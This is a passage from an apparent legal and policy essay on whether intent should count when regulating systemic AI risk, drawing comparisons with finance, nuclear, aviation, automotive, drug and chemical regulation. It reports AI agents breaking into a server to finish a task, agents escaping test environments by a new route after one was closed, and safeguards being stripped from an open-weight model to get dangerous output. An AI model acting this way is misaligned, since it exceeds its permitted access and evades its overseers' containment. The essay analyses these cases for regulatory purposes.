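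The faulty routine in Case C suits strict liability best, since the claimant does not have to prove that an engineer was careless. Unlike the fertiliser, the routine was already flawed when it left the model, and thousands of programmers used it unchanged. A claimant in the United States would still have to persuade a court that a few lines of generated code are a product, or that the model that wrote them was defectively designed. Under the new EU directive, a patient whose treatment failed could claim against the maker of the hospital's software, provided the program was on the market after the directive took effect. The patient's right to compensation would be the same if an engineer at the AI provider had noticed the flaw and let it through. In the United States, a court could respond to that engineer's recklessness by adding punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant.

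### Compensation afterwards and duties beforehand

Product law can do without the maker's intent, but that is only weak support for ignoring intent in the law on systemic risk. Product liability compensates an identifiable victim after an injury, and courts can ignore the maker's aims because the victim's loss does not depend on them. The AI Act's duties on systemic risk apply before anyone is hurt, when the number of people who want to misuse the model can still change the provider's estimate of the risk.

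Liability also works poorly when harm is spread thinly across many people or exceeds what the provider can pay. If an outage costs ten million people €20 each, the total is €200 million, but hardly anyone will sue individually over €20. If a disaster causes €50 billion of damage and the provider has €5 billion, victims can recover at most a tenth of their losses from the provider's own assets. The threat of a lawsuit gives the provider no financial reason to worry about the other €45 billion. Damage to an election or to public security may leave no individual with a claim.

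A successful product liability claim does not show that a risk was systemic. *Garcia* concerned the death of one boy, and his mother did not have to prove that the app endangered anyone else.

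## How other sectors separate accidents from attacks

Rules for banks, chemical plants, nuclear reactors, airlines, cars and medicines apply before anyone is hurt, as do the AI Act's duties on systemic risk. Regulators in these sectors have dealt with intent in three ways. Financial and chemical regulators mostly disregard it and consider how bad a disruption or explosion could be. The nuclear, aviation and car sectors have one set of rules for accidents and another for attacks, even though both can cause the same harm. American drug law starts from intent, so the same substance can be a drug or an ordinary product depending on what its maker or seller intends it for.

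### Systemic risk in finance

In April 2009, during the financial crisis, G20 leaders asked how to tell which banks, markets and financial instruments were systemically important. The reply came in October from the International Monetary Fund, the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators. Their *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009) defines systemic risk as the risk that all or part of the financial system will break down, disrupting financial services and possibly seriously damaging the real economy, meaning the production and sale of goods and services.

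The definition does not mention intent, and the shock can start inside or outside the financial system. An outage at a payments company can therefore cause a systemic event whether it results from a ransomware attack or a bad update. The definition excludes some disasters, but only because of how the damage spreads. A collapse in share prices is not a systemic event if it only makes people feel poorer and spend less, but it is one if it weakens the banks and they lend less.

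A financial crisis can happen without anyone wanting it, so considering intent would add little. The IMF, BIS and FSB explain that every financial institution has an incentive to manage its own risks and returns, but not to consider how its risk-taking affects the rest of the system. Similarly, none of the employers in Case E considers what happens when all the others reject the same applicants.

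The guidance uses three criteria to identify systemic importance. Size is the volume of services an institution provides. Substitutability is how easily others could provide the same services if it failed. Interconnectedness covers the links through which trouble at one institution makes trouble at others more likely. Small institutions can also be systemically important as a group if they get into trouble at the same time.

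These criteria apply well to general-purpose models. A popular model is large in this sense, and a hospital that has built its software around one model may be unable to switch quickly. In Case C, a faulty routine spreads into thousands of programs. Most are unimportant individually, but they all fail within the same hour.

Substitutability is more complicated for AI because it has opposite effects on accidents and attacks. If a model has many close substitutes, an outage matters less, but a criminal turned away by one provider can go to another, so each provider's precautions achieve less. The financial definition also assumes that part of the system breaks down. But in Case A, where a criminal uses a model to extort money from several hundred companies, the model works properly, and the damage comes from what it can do.

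The guidance avoids precise thresholds, partly because firms would try to stay just below them and partly because an institution's importance changes with the state of the economy. The AI Act's presumption based on training computation uses such a threshold, although the Commission's power to add further models reduces the problem.

### Chemical plants and major accidents

The EU's Seveso III Directive is named after an Italian town that a chemical plant contaminated with dioxin in 1976. It applies to sites that hold more than a set quantity of dangerous substances. A site with 10 tonnes of chlorine has basic duties, and one with 25 tonnes has stricter duties, including a detailed safety report. Operators must also count substances that could foreseeably form if a process went out of control, as the dioxin at Seveso did.

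A "major accident" under the directive is an event such as a large emission, fire or explosion that results from "uncontrolled developments" at a site and seriously endangers people or the environment. Such developments can begin when a worker opens the wrong valve by mistake or a saboteur opens it on purpose. The directive's instructions for safety reports concentrate on operating failures, neighbouring sites and natural disasters, but Germany's regulation implementing the directive expressly requires operators to guard against interference by unauthorised people.

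The computation threshold in the AI Act resembles the tonnage thresholds in Seveso III, since a regulator can apply either without knowing anyone's plans. Seveso III also covers substances that might form by accident, and a model can similarly acquire a dangerous ability that its developers never tried to give it. But two models trained with the same amount of computation can differ greatly in what they can do, while a tonne of chlorine has the same properties everywhere. Chlorine also stays in its tank unless something goes wrong, so inspectors can map the area at risk, whereas providers release models for people everywhere to use.

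### Nuclear safety and nuclear security

Nuclear regulators use intent to divide their work. *The Interface Between Safety and Security at Nuclear Power Plants* (2010), a report by an expert group that advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes nuclear safety as operating a plant properly, preventing accidents and limiting their consequences. It describes nuclear security as preventing, detecting and responding to theft, sabotage, unauthorised access and other "malicious acts". Earthquakes, burst pipes and operators' mistakes are therefore safety matters, while security deals with people trying to get round the plant's defences.

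In both accidents and attacks, the harm is a large release of radioactive material. The expert group also considers the acceptable risk to be "presumptively the same" for both. The division between accidents and attacks concerns how to prevent a release and does not treat either kind as more serious.

Under a newer IAEA definition, which Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2023* (2023) quotes, security concerns "criminal or intentional unauthorized acts". Read literally, this definition no longer requires malice. An engineer who disables an alarm without permission to finish his shift early commits an intentional unauthorised act, even though he wants no harm. Under the older wording, his shortcut would have been a safety matter. A regime based on intent therefore still has to specify whether it means intent to act or intent to harm.

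Nuclear safety and nuclear security also have separate histories. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 led to two international safety conventions in less than a year. Security began with the fear that somebody would steal material for a bomb, and governments expanded it greatly after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The IAEA's *A Systems View of Nuclear Security and Nuclear Safety*, a 2023 report by two of the agency's advisory groups, describes how attitudes to radioactive sources, such as those in hospital equipment, also changed. People once thought that the most radioactive sources were "self-protected", since normal precautions against accidental exposure seemed sufficient. That reasoning fails for terrorists who are willing to die, so regulators had to change their assumptions about people's intentions, even though the sources were no more radioactive than before.

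### What differs in practice

Safety engineers often estimate how likely each failure is and combine the probabilities. Security specialists can rarely do this, because an attacker chooses the time and the weakest point. Instead, the government typically writes a "design basis threat", which describes the attackers that a plant must be able to resist. The operator defends the plant up to that level, and the police or the army deal with anything worse. The government writes the description because it has intelligence that the operator lacks, and it may need to revise it as the threat changes.

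Nuclear safety and nuclear security also treat information differently. Operators should share the details of an accident so that other plants can avoid the same mistake, but they should tell as few people as possible about a security weakness, such as a hole in a fence. Even safety information can be dangerous, because an analysis of which failures would lead to a meltdown could also be used to plan sabotage.

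Security also involves more agencies, including intelligence services, police, bomb disposal teams and courts. Two international conventions require states to make certain malicious acts involving nuclear material punishable, while the safety conventions do not. Many countries nevertheless prefer one regulator for both safety and security, because measures that help one can harm the other. For example, a barrier that delays intruders can also delay the fire brigade or trap workers trying to leave.

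Many measures protect against both accidents and attacks. At a nuclear plant, a thick containment building holds in radiation and also keeps out attackers. Duplicate safety systems protect against a broken pump and force a saboteur to disable several targets. The advisory groups would like the IAEA to develop its safety standards and security guidance through a common process. A joint task force outlined a merger of the two series in 2009, but this had not happened by 2023. The agency has, however, combined safety and security terms in a single glossary, which it introduces in *In nuclear safety and security, what is meant by a cliff edge*.

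AI providers face several of the same problems. If a provider discovers a way round its model's safeguards, publishing it helps other providers fix the same weakness but also helps criminals exploit it. A filter that refuses all requests about breaking into computers can stop an attacker, but it can also block a hospital's security team during an attack. Providers also know less than governments about who is planning an attack, so it could be useful to have a design basis threat for AI that specifies whether a provider's safeguards have to withstand an amateur or a foreign intelligence service.

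The comparison is weaker on access. A nuclear plant has a fence and can check the background of everyone who works inside it. A model's attackers may be paying customers who use the same interface as everyone else, and a provider cannot watch people who download its model. Case B involves neither kind of attacker, because the AI agent itself breaks into a server to finish its report. The closest nuclear equivalent is an employee who misuses legitimate access. The IAEA's expert group observes that precautions against human error also protect against such insiders. Similarly, an agent with only the login details it needs can do less damage, whether it makes a mistake or deliberately looks for a way around the rules.

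### Aviation accidents and unlawful interference

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations body, publishes its standards as annexes to a 1944 convention. Annex 13, first adopted in 1951, covers accident investigations, whose sole purpose is to prevent further accidents. Annex 17, adopted in 1974, covers hijackings, bombings and other "acts of unlawful interference". Investigators normally publish their final accident reports, but the detailed guidance for *Annex 17 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2022) is in a restricted manual. States must report acts of unlawful interference to ICAO after resolving them, and ICAO's *Reporting of Acts of Unlawful Interference* explains that the data helps the organization study security trends.

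Investigators often do not know at first whether a crash was an accident, so the rules need a way to move a case between the two annexes. According to the amendment history in ICAO's *Annex 13* (2024), an amendment adopted in 1975 deals with investigators informing the security authorities when necessary. Another, from 1994, separates the safety investigation from any proceedings to assign blame or liability, so investigators can study a deliberate act without prosecuting it.

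Definitions of unlawful interference mostly list acts by people who have no right to control an aircraft. The list in SKYbrary's *Unlawful Interference* (2026), for example, includes seizure, hostage-taking and forcible intrusion. A pilot who crashes on purpose already controls the aircraft. ANAC's *acts of unlawful interference*, from the glossary of Brazil's aviation authority, covers him more clearly because it also includes using an aircraft in service "for the purpose of causing death".

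On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of a Germanwings flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf waited until the captain had left the cockpit, then locked the door and set the autopilot to descend. The captain could not get back in. The aircraft hit a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. Airlines had installed reinforced cockpit doors after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Crew members outside could open the door with an emergency code if the pilots fell unconscious, but anyone in the cockpit could override the code, presumably because a hijacker might force a crew member to reveal it. The designers had allowed for unconscious pilots and for attackers outside the cockpit, but in this case the attacker was one of the pilots.

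France's accident investigators, the BEA, concluded that the co-pilot had deliberately crashed Germanwings Flight 9525 in 2015. They also found that security requirements for the cockpit door had made it impossible to enter in time. Their recommendations dealt mainly with pilots' mental health, the limits of medical confidentiality and pilots' fear of losing their income if they reported an illness. A purely criminal inquiry would have had little reason to examine these matters once the only suspect was dead. European regulators also recommended having two people in the cockpit at all times, but made this optional the following year.

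In March 2026, ICAO announced that states had ended some safety investigations or handed them over entirely to other organisations. It linked its concern to recent accidents in which people suspected unlawful interference. Some safety reports came late and others never appeared, so airlines may have missed lessons that could prevent further crashes. ICAO has amended Annex 13 to give investigators unrestricted access to evidence without delay. New guidance suggests that a state with a conflict of interest could delegate the investigation or invite outside observers. These changes will apply from November 2028.

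A criminal investigation could also displace a safety investigation after an AI incident. Hugging Face, for example, reported the July 2026 break-in to law enforcement before it knew that OpenAI's tests had caused it. If the law had required officials to choose between a safety investigation and a criminal one then, they would probably have chosen the criminal one. But much of the useful information was about unsolvable test tasks, ignored alarms and weak isolation, and uncovering it did not depend on finding a criminal. AI also has no permanent public investigators like those in aviation, so METR had to rely on the access that OpenAI gave it.

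### Faults, misuse and cyberattacks in cars

Car makers divide causes more finely. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has separate standards for electronic faults, for systems that work as designed but are not good enough, and for cyberattacks. A car that brakes hard on an empty motorway could fall under any of them:

| Why the car braked | Standard | What the engineers assess |
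|---|---|---|
| A short circuit in the braking computer | ISO 26262 | How severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where the fault is dangerous, and whether the driver could regain control |
| A working camera mistook a poster for a pedestrian | ISO 21448 | Whether the system performs well enough in the conditions it will meet, including reasonably foreseeable misuse |
| An attacker sent the brakes a false message | ISO/SAE 21434 | How bad the effects would be and how feasible the attack is |

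Under ISO 26262, the three assessments together produce a grade from A to D, and a higher grade requires stricter engineering. ISO/SAE 21434 uses frequency differently, because engineers cannot predict from past driving data when an attacker will strike. They can instead consider how much time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment an attack would need, without guessing the attacker's motive. François and colleagues similarly suggest that AI developers should consider what users are able to do, and this approach gives providers a practical way to assess deliberate harm.

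ISO 21448 is the most relevant of the three for AI because it covers hazards that arise without a broken part. The coding model in Case C also works in the ordinary sense, but it is not reliable enough for programmers who stop checking its output. The standard also covers drivers who trust an assistance system too much. But engineers who apply it start from a description of the function and the roads where the car will use it. A provider of a general-purpose model has no comparable description, and users may ask for things that nobody at the company has considered.

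The divisions also leave some risks that no team covers. ISO 21448 excludes deliberate actions that clearly violate a system's intended use, which engineers call feature abuse. Suppose a driver hangs a weight on the steering wheel so that the car's sensors register hands on it. No part is faulty and nobody has hacked the car, so each engineering team could reasonably think another team is responsible. The same could happen with the break-in in Case B, which nobody requested, since the safety staff might call it an attack and the security staff might call it a model error.

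### Intended use in American drug law

The maker's intent matters much more in American drug law. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a product is generally a drug if it is intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or if it is not food and is intended to affect the structure or function of the body. The definition of a medical device is similar. Peppermint oil sold as a flavouring is a food ingredient, but the same oil sold as a treatment for bowel pain is a drug, and the seller may need approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

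Two FDA regulations, 21 CFR 201.128 for drugs and 801.4 for devices, define intended use as the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for the labelling. The FDA can infer this intent from labels, advertisements, what sales staff tell customers, the product's design or composition, and the circumstances in which the company distributes it. The FDA may therefore find that a company intends people to swallow its capsules even if it labels the bottle "not for human consumption". The AI Act's "intended purpose" depends on a narrower set of evidence, namely the provider's own documents and sales material.

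A company's intent is harder to determine when it knows that customers use its product in another way. American doctors may lawfully prescribe an approved drug for a condition that the approval does not cover (off-label use), and the manufacturer often learns of this from its sales data. Until 2021, the regulations stated that a manufacturer with such knowledge had to provide adequate labelling for the additional use. Taken literally, this meant that a company could give its drug a new intended use, and break the law, merely by learning what doctors were doing.

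The FDA removed that sentence in August 2021. Under the amended regulations, a company is not regarded as intending an unapproved use of an authorised product "based solely on that firm's knowledge" that health professionals prescribe or use it that way. Alongside other evidence, knowledge can still help to prove what the *Model Penal Code* calls purpose. If a drug is approved only for adults and the company sends sales staff to children's doctors, for example, those visits suggest that it wants the off-label sales.

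In 1996, the FDA used similar evidence to claim authority over cigarettes, because manufacturers knew that people smoked them for nicotine's effects and designed them to deliver it. The companies replied that they made no medical claims. The US Supreme Court ruled against the FDA in 2000 because other legislation showed that Congress had not given it that authority. The Court did not decide whether a company can intend a medical effect that it never advertises.

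This approach works well for models built or marketed for a particular task. In Case D, a provider builds a weak model solely to defraud elderly people. If the provider called it a "letter-writing assistant", an inspector using the FDA's method could judge its purpose from its training data and the messages it sends rather than its name. The same method could identify a chatbot that a company sells as a therapist, even if its terms of use deny that it gives medical advice.

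The intended-use test works badly for the most dangerous abilities of general-purpose models, because providers neither advertise them nor want customers to use them. A regulator that waited for evidence of intended use might never assess whether a model can help someone make a weapon. The exception for off-label use is a poor precedent for AI because it applies to products that the FDA has authorised for at least one use, and a trained doctor decides whether each patient should take the risk. A member of the public who asks a chatbot for a drug dose has no such protection.

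### Explosives precursors and dangerous biology

Some regulators deal with products that are useful to almost everyone but that a few people could use to cause harm. After attackers in Europe made bombs from household and agricultural chemicals, the EU adopted Regulation 2019/1148 on explosives precursors, which has applied since February 2021. It bars the public from buying certain substances above set concentrations, except under licence in member states that have a licensing system. For hydrogen peroxide, found in hair bleach and disinfectants, the limit is 12 per cent, and a licence can allow up to 35 per cent. Most people who want a stronger solution have innocent reasons, but the ban applies to them too because shops cannot reliably tell which buyers intend harm.

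The customer's intent matters more when a business buys the chemicals. The seller must check the buyer's identity and trade, and ask what the buyer will use the substance for. A sale is suspicious if there are reasonable grounds to think that somebody intends to make explosives illegally. The seller may have such grounds if the buyer cannot explain the purpose, wants an unusual quantity or insists on paying a large sum in cash. Sellers must report suspicious transactions, significant thefts and significant disappearances within 24 hours. These duties demand more of sellers than the American courts demanded of manufacturers in the fertiliser cases, where they refused to make them pay for bombings. However, the EU's rules are meant to prevent attacks, while the American cases were about compensation for victims.

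An AI provider could combine the two methods by withholding the most dangerous abilities from the general public and checking the identity and purpose of specialists who need them. It can sometimes monitor customers more closely than a chemical shop can, because it also sees their requests after the sale. But this works only if the provider keeps control of the model. A thief who runs out of hydrogen peroxide has to steal more, whereas anyone who downloads a model can copy it indefinitely without making a purchase that a seller might find suspicious. AI also has no simple equivalent of diluting hydrogen peroxide to 12 per cent, because a request for help with a computer vulnerability can be identical whether the user wants to repair it or exploit it.

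In biological research, a scientist may create a dangerous virus while trying to prevent a pandemic. A US government policy of May 2024 covered federally funded life sciences research if people could reasonably anticipate that its results could be misapplied to do serious harm with little or no modification. It also covered work that could reasonably be expected to produce certain pathogens capable of causing a pandemic. Good intentions did not exempt researchers from the policy, and their institutions and the funding agency had to assess the risks and benefits and agree on precautions before the work began.

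The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that told officials to revise or replace it within 120 days. Until a new policy was in place, the order also paused federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning certain work that makes a pathogen more harmful or easier to spread. Officials missed the deadline, which left laboratories uncertain about which projects they could continue. The order covers research that could significantly affect society and would "seek or achieve" one of seven listed outcomes, such as making a pathogen resistant to treatment. As in the AI Act's ban on manipulation, a dangerous aim is enough but isn't required, because an unintended result also counts.

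Pathogen research is the closest match for developing advanced AI models. In both cases, well-meaning people may create something that a terrorist could use or that could escape by accident, and they can assess that danger before they proceed. But the US government can enforce its policy on pathogen research by withholding grants, while private investors and customers pay for most advanced AI models. A laboratory can also describe the pathogen it plans to modify, whereas an AI developer often discovers what a model can do only after training it.

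## Arguments for and against giving intent a place

Financial regulators disregard intent, while nuclear regulators divide their work according to it, each for reasons that suit their sector. For AI, intent could be a condition for classifying a risk as systemic, a limit on providers' liability, or a fact that assessors record about each risk. Several arguments that seem to support making intent a condition for systemic risk justify only a limit on liability.

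### Against intent as a condition

The simplest argument starts from the victims:

1. Regulators classify risks as systemic so that providers will prevent large-scale harm.
2. A harm of a given size is equally bad whether or not anyone intended it.
3. Intent should therefore not decide whether a risk is systemic.

The IAEA's expert group takes this view of nuclear plants, presuming that the same level of risk is acceptable from accidents and from sabotage. Deliberate harm may be worse than its death toll suggests, since a terrorist attack also frightens people who were nowhere near it. That would justify giving attacks extra weight, but accidents would still belong on the list.

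Two risks with equal expected harm do not require equal spending. In an invented example, an attack and an accident each have a 1 per cent chance of killing 1,000 people this year, an expected toll of 10 deaths each. If €1 million would halve the chance of the accident but reduce the chance of the attack by only a tenth, the provider should spend it on the accident, because that prevents five expected deaths instead of one. This argument is about classification, and courts can still punish the attacker more harshly than a careless engineer.

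A different objection applies only to general-purpose models:

1. Providers have to assess a model's risks before they release it.
2. At that point the model has no single purpose, and its future users have countless different ones.
3. An intent condition therefore has nothing definite to apply to.

A critic could answer that America's FDA infers a product's intended use from its design and marketing, and that an AI regulator could similarly infer a provider's intent from how it trains a model. A provider that trains a model on thousands of hacking exercises plainly wants it to be good at hacking. But the provider may plan to sell the model to companies that defend networks, so the training alone doesn't show that it intends harm.

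The critic could appeal to users' intent instead, but every popular model would then meet the condition, so it would not distinguish between them. If one user in a million wants to attack a hospital, a model with 100 million users has about 100 such users. This objection is much weaker for a model built for one task, such as the fraud model in Case D. It also has little bearing on liability, because after an attack a court can examine what one user wanted from one request.

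The next argument is about evidence:

1. Most evidence of what a provider knew is in the provider's hands, and some of it exists only if the provider runs tests.
2. If a rule covers only harms that the provider intended or knew about, a provider that tests less is less likely to fall under it.
3. Some providers will respond to that incentive.
4. Such a rule will therefore leave some dangers undiscovered.

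An Illinois bill, SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, prompted this kind of criticism in 2026. Under the bill, a developer that publishes a safety protocol and a report on its model would not be liable for a "critical harm" unless it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A critical harm is one that kills or seriously injures at least 100 people, or causes at least $1 billion of property damage, through certain weapons or a model's autonomous conduct.

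Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, quotes two law professors who opposed this approach. Anat Lior of Drexel University said that fault typically does not matter when companies do highly dangerous things, and that proving intent would be "very hard". Gabriel Weil of Touro University called the approach "pretty indefensible".

The argument that intent requirements reward ignorance is strong against a rule that requires purpose or actual knowledge, but much weaker against an objective standard, such as what a developer had reason to know. One provision of SB 3444 uses a similar standard, exempting a developer from publishing the documents for a new model if it does not "reasonably foresee" a material difference from one it has already evaluated. A developer that had refused to look would struggle to argue that its lack of foresight was reasonable. Courts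 can also treat people who deliberately avoid learning a fact as if they knew it.

SB 3444 also keeps the developer's intent out of its definition of critical harm, so the developer's state of mind would affect only liability. The bill has made little progress. In May 2026, *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) quoted testimony in which OpenAI, which had supported the bill, said it did not support the liability shield. The following week, the state senate sent the bill back to its Assignments committee (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026).

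The last argument against a condition concerns structural harm:

1. Some large-scale harms result from many separate decisions, and nobody intends them.
2. These harms can be as serious as an attack.
3. A definition that requires intent wrongly excludes them.

Someone might argue that such harms are sometimes intended. In Case E, the provider of the hiring model could work out from its customer list that the same people must be losing out everywhere. If it then carried on, it would know about the harm, and some courts count that as intent. But the applicants were shut out before the provider noticed, so this would join the list of risks only after the damage had begun.

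Reserving the word "systemic" for unintended harms, as some taxonomies nearly do, creates the opposite problem. Suppose the employers in Case E agreed to use the model to keep union members out of work. The model would exclude people in much the same way as before, but the risk would no longer count as systemic because of the agreement. Without the agreement, no one intends the harm, which is an obstacle to liability because each applicant would have to show that a particular employer did something wrong.

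### For a limit on what providers answer for

Arguments for giving intent more weight mostly come from the American debate about who should pay. One concerns general tools:

1. A general tool has many lawful uses and some criminal ones.
2. Its maker cannot control what each customer does with it.
3. It is unfair to make a company answer for harm that it neither wanted nor could prevent, and doing so discourages useful products.
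4. A provider should therefore answer for a customer's crime only if it intended the crime.

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) goes at least as far, recommending that Congress stop states from penalising AI developers for "a third party’s unlawful conduct involving their models". It lists no exception for a developer that wanted the crime to happen, though states could still enforce their general laws. Jenner & Block's *Takeaways from the White House’s Framework for Artificial Intelligence* compares the potential shield to the statutory defences that protect gun manufacturers. Proskauer's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position* explains that the proposal is a limit on state penalties, which makes it different from Section 230, the US law that stops courts from treating online platforms as the publishers of their users'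 posts.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that providers lack control. A provider that runs a model on its own servers can test it, filter requests and close accounts. This partial control supports a duty to take reasonable precautions rather than an intent requirement. The best reply is that every missing precaution looks obvious after a disaster, so a provider can't know in advance what a jury will consider reasonable. That is a fair worry, but a published list of required safeguards would address it more directly than requiring intent would.

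The argument concerns liability. In Case A, a regulator could call the risk systemic, make the provider restrict the model, and still leave the extortionist to pay all the damages. The White House seems to accept this distinction between liability and risk. The same framework calls for national security agencies to have the technical skill to understand what the most advanced models can do, and to plan for the dangers.

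A closely related argument is about blame:

1. A person who deliberately does wrong deserves the blame for it.
2. That person's blame leaves none for anyone else.
3. The developer of a model that a criminal uses is therefore not to blame.

The RedState opinion article *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026) compares making AI companies liable for hacking to making car manufacturers pay for a robbery because the robbers escaped in one of their cars. But blaming one person fully doesn't reduce the blame on another. If a guard leaves a door open and a burglar gets in, the burglar is fully to blame for the burglary and the guard is still to blame for leaving the door open.

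The comparison with cars has some merit when a model gives a criminal ordinary help, such as correcting the grammar in a ransom note. It is weaker when the model plans and carries out the attack, because a car, unlike a model, cannot recognise a crime and refuse to help. It does not work for the "rogue" agents that prompted the proposal RedState was criticising, because in those cases there may be no person who intended a crime.

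Senator Josh Hawley, who made that proposal, prefers the principle "if you break it, you pay for it", according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. The AI Agent Accountability Act, which he and Senator Chris Murphy announced in October 2026, is less strict than that principle. A developer would be liable if it knew or had reason to know that its agents could hack but did not install reasonable safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. This could cover an event like the break-in at Hugging Face, where no person is known to have intended the access. An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that "recklessly" causes damage, which leaves open whether the operator or the software must be reckless.

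Other bills use intent to shift responsibility between companies. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (2026) would make a deployer liable as if it were the developer when the deployer causes harm by intentionally misusing a product contrary to the express warranty. The federal AI LEAD Act would also allow claims against deployers for intentional misuse, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems*.

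Providers can shift responsibility by contract without mentioning intent. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that one major provider's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. In Case B, such a term could leave the firm that wanted the report to bear the cost of the agent's break-in. But the organisation that owns the server never agreed to those terms. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that a bill proposed in Congress, the CLAIM Act, would make it easier for such third parties to sue developers. Neither the contract term nor the bill would change how likely a break-in is to spread, so neither would change how it is classified.

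The third argument for a limit is about cost:

1. Duties that apply regardless of fault cost money even for careful developers.
2. Small developers cannot easily absorb the cost, and open-weight developers, which let anyone download their models, cannot control a model after release.
3. Losing these developers would harm competition and research.
4. Such duties should therefore apply only to developers that intend harm or are otherwise at fault.

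A pending New Jersey bill shows why small companies might worry. According to the National Law Review's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products*, a chatbot provider would be liable for any injury a user suffers from using the chatbot, even if the provider had taken all reasonable care. The bill covers anyone who makes a chatbot available, so it might apply to a shop with an automated assistant on its website. It also requires monthly risk assessments. If such duties cost, hypothetically, $1 million a year, they would take a fifth of a $5 million budget but only 0.01 per cent of a $10 billion one.

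But legislators can exempt small developers without considering intent. SB 3444, for example, would apply only to developers of models that took more than 10^26 computational operations to train or cost more than $100 million in computation.

Size thresholds do not help large open-weight developers. The Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) says that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models, arguing that they strengthen defence and transparency. It also says that users can remove these models' safeguards, and that the security company Mindgard got one of them, Kimi K3, to produce dangerous information about cyberattacks and biological weapons. A developer cannot recall such a model after publishing it, so the developer's good intentions do not protect the public. However, the developer can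 test what the model does without its safeguards before releasing it.

The cost argument is more relevant to classification than the arguments about tools and blame, because calling a risk systemic imposes duties. But it shows only that some duties may be too expensive, and an intent requirement is a poor way to reduce their cost.

### For recording intent because adversaries adapt

Even if intent is not a condition, assessors may have good reason to record it:

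1. An assessor needs to know how likely a harmful attempt is to succeed.
2. For accidental faults, tests and past failures often give a reasonable estimate.
3. A person who wants to cause harm chooses when, how and how often to try, and reacts to the defences.
4. The same safeguard can therefore protect well against faults and badly against people, so the assessor should record which of them it has to stop.

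Suppose a safeguard stops 99 per cent of harmful attempts. If ten attempts occur by accident, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6 per cent. If an attacker deliberately makes 500 attempts, the chance rises to 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99.3 per cent. It reaches 50 per cent after 69 attempts. To keep the attacker's chance of success to about one in ten, the safeguard would have to stop about 99.98 per cent of attempts, or the provider would have to block the attacker after ten.

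The formula doesn't include intent, so 500 accidental attempts would give the same result. Intent matters because it explains why someone keeps trying after hundreds of failures. A model that pursues a goal may also keep trying. After staff closed one way out of their test environment, OpenAI's agents found another. Assessors therefore need to consider persistence by models as well as by people.

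The calculation assumes that each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, whatever happened in the others. If the safeguard instead always fails on 1 per cent of topics and always works on the rest, someone who repeats one randomly chosen request 500 times still has only a 1 per cent chance of succeeding. Learning raises an attacker's chances. An attacker who starts with a 1 per cent chance and gains one percentage point with each attempt has about a 43 per cent chance of success within ten attempts. The provider can learn too, for example by noticing a run of refused requests and closing the account. Accidents can also depend on one another, as in Case C, where thousands of programs contain the same faulty routine and fail together.

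The operations researcher Gerald Brown and the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox think the problem is more fundamental than repeated attempts. In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011), they criticise a formula that multiplies the probability of an attack by its chance of success and its consequences. A patient attacker waits for a day when his chances are good, so his success rate depends on his patience, which the formula leaves out. An attacker who learns of an assessment can also make it wrong. For example, experts might rank five possible attacks by likelihood. If an attacker knows the ranking and avoids the top two because he expects strong defences there, the attacks the experts thought most likely will never happen.

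Keeping the assessment secret does not solve the problem, because the attacker can do research of his own. In one of Brown and Cox's examples, attack A has a 30 per cent chance of success and attack B a 60 per cent chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can concentrate on one of them, which reduces its death toll to 100,000, or divide the budget, which reduces both to 200,000. Attack B looks like the obvious choice for an attacker, so the defender is tempted to concentrate on B. The expected deaths, worked out from the example's figures, depend on what the attacker can find out first:

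| Defence | Attacker learns nothing new | Attacker learns whether B would work | Attacker learns whether each would work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Divided between A and B | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

Concentrating on B is better only if the attacker learns nothing. If he can discover that an attack on B would fail, he will switch to A, which the defender has left open. Brown and Cox recommend that a defender who does not know what the attacker can learn choose the option with the smallest worst-case loss, which here means dividing the budget. Equipment failures do not depend on what anyone knows about the defenses, so an engineer who knew that B was twice as likely to fail as A could concentrate on B without making A more likely to fail.

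Barry Ezell and colleagues, whose work Brown and Cox criticise, had argued that all probabilities depend on what the assessor knows, for terrorism just as for natural or engineered systems. Ezell replied that his group had already identified the limitations described in Brown and Cox's article. In their response, *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), Brown and Cox complain that he does not refute any of their technical points. They argue that asking analysts to imagine what terrorists know may be worse than useless when the terrorists know something the analysts do not.

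Brown and Cox's example shows convincingly that an assessor has to estimate different things when somebody is trying to cause the harm. That is enough to justify recording intent, even though their examples are deliberately simple and hypothetical. Ezell's side is right that a defender can assign a probability to almost anything, including what an attacker might discover. Brown and Cox accept that such modelling is possible, and their own example depends on it, but their case for recording intent doesn't require estimates to be impossible.

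This is an argument about assessing a risk, so it gives no reason to exclude accidents from the list or to decide who pays.

### Countermeasures and mixed causes

A more practical argument for recording intent is about prevention:

1. A provider has to choose measures against each risk it identifies.
2. Identity checks and account closures work against hostile users, while further training and better testing work against faults.
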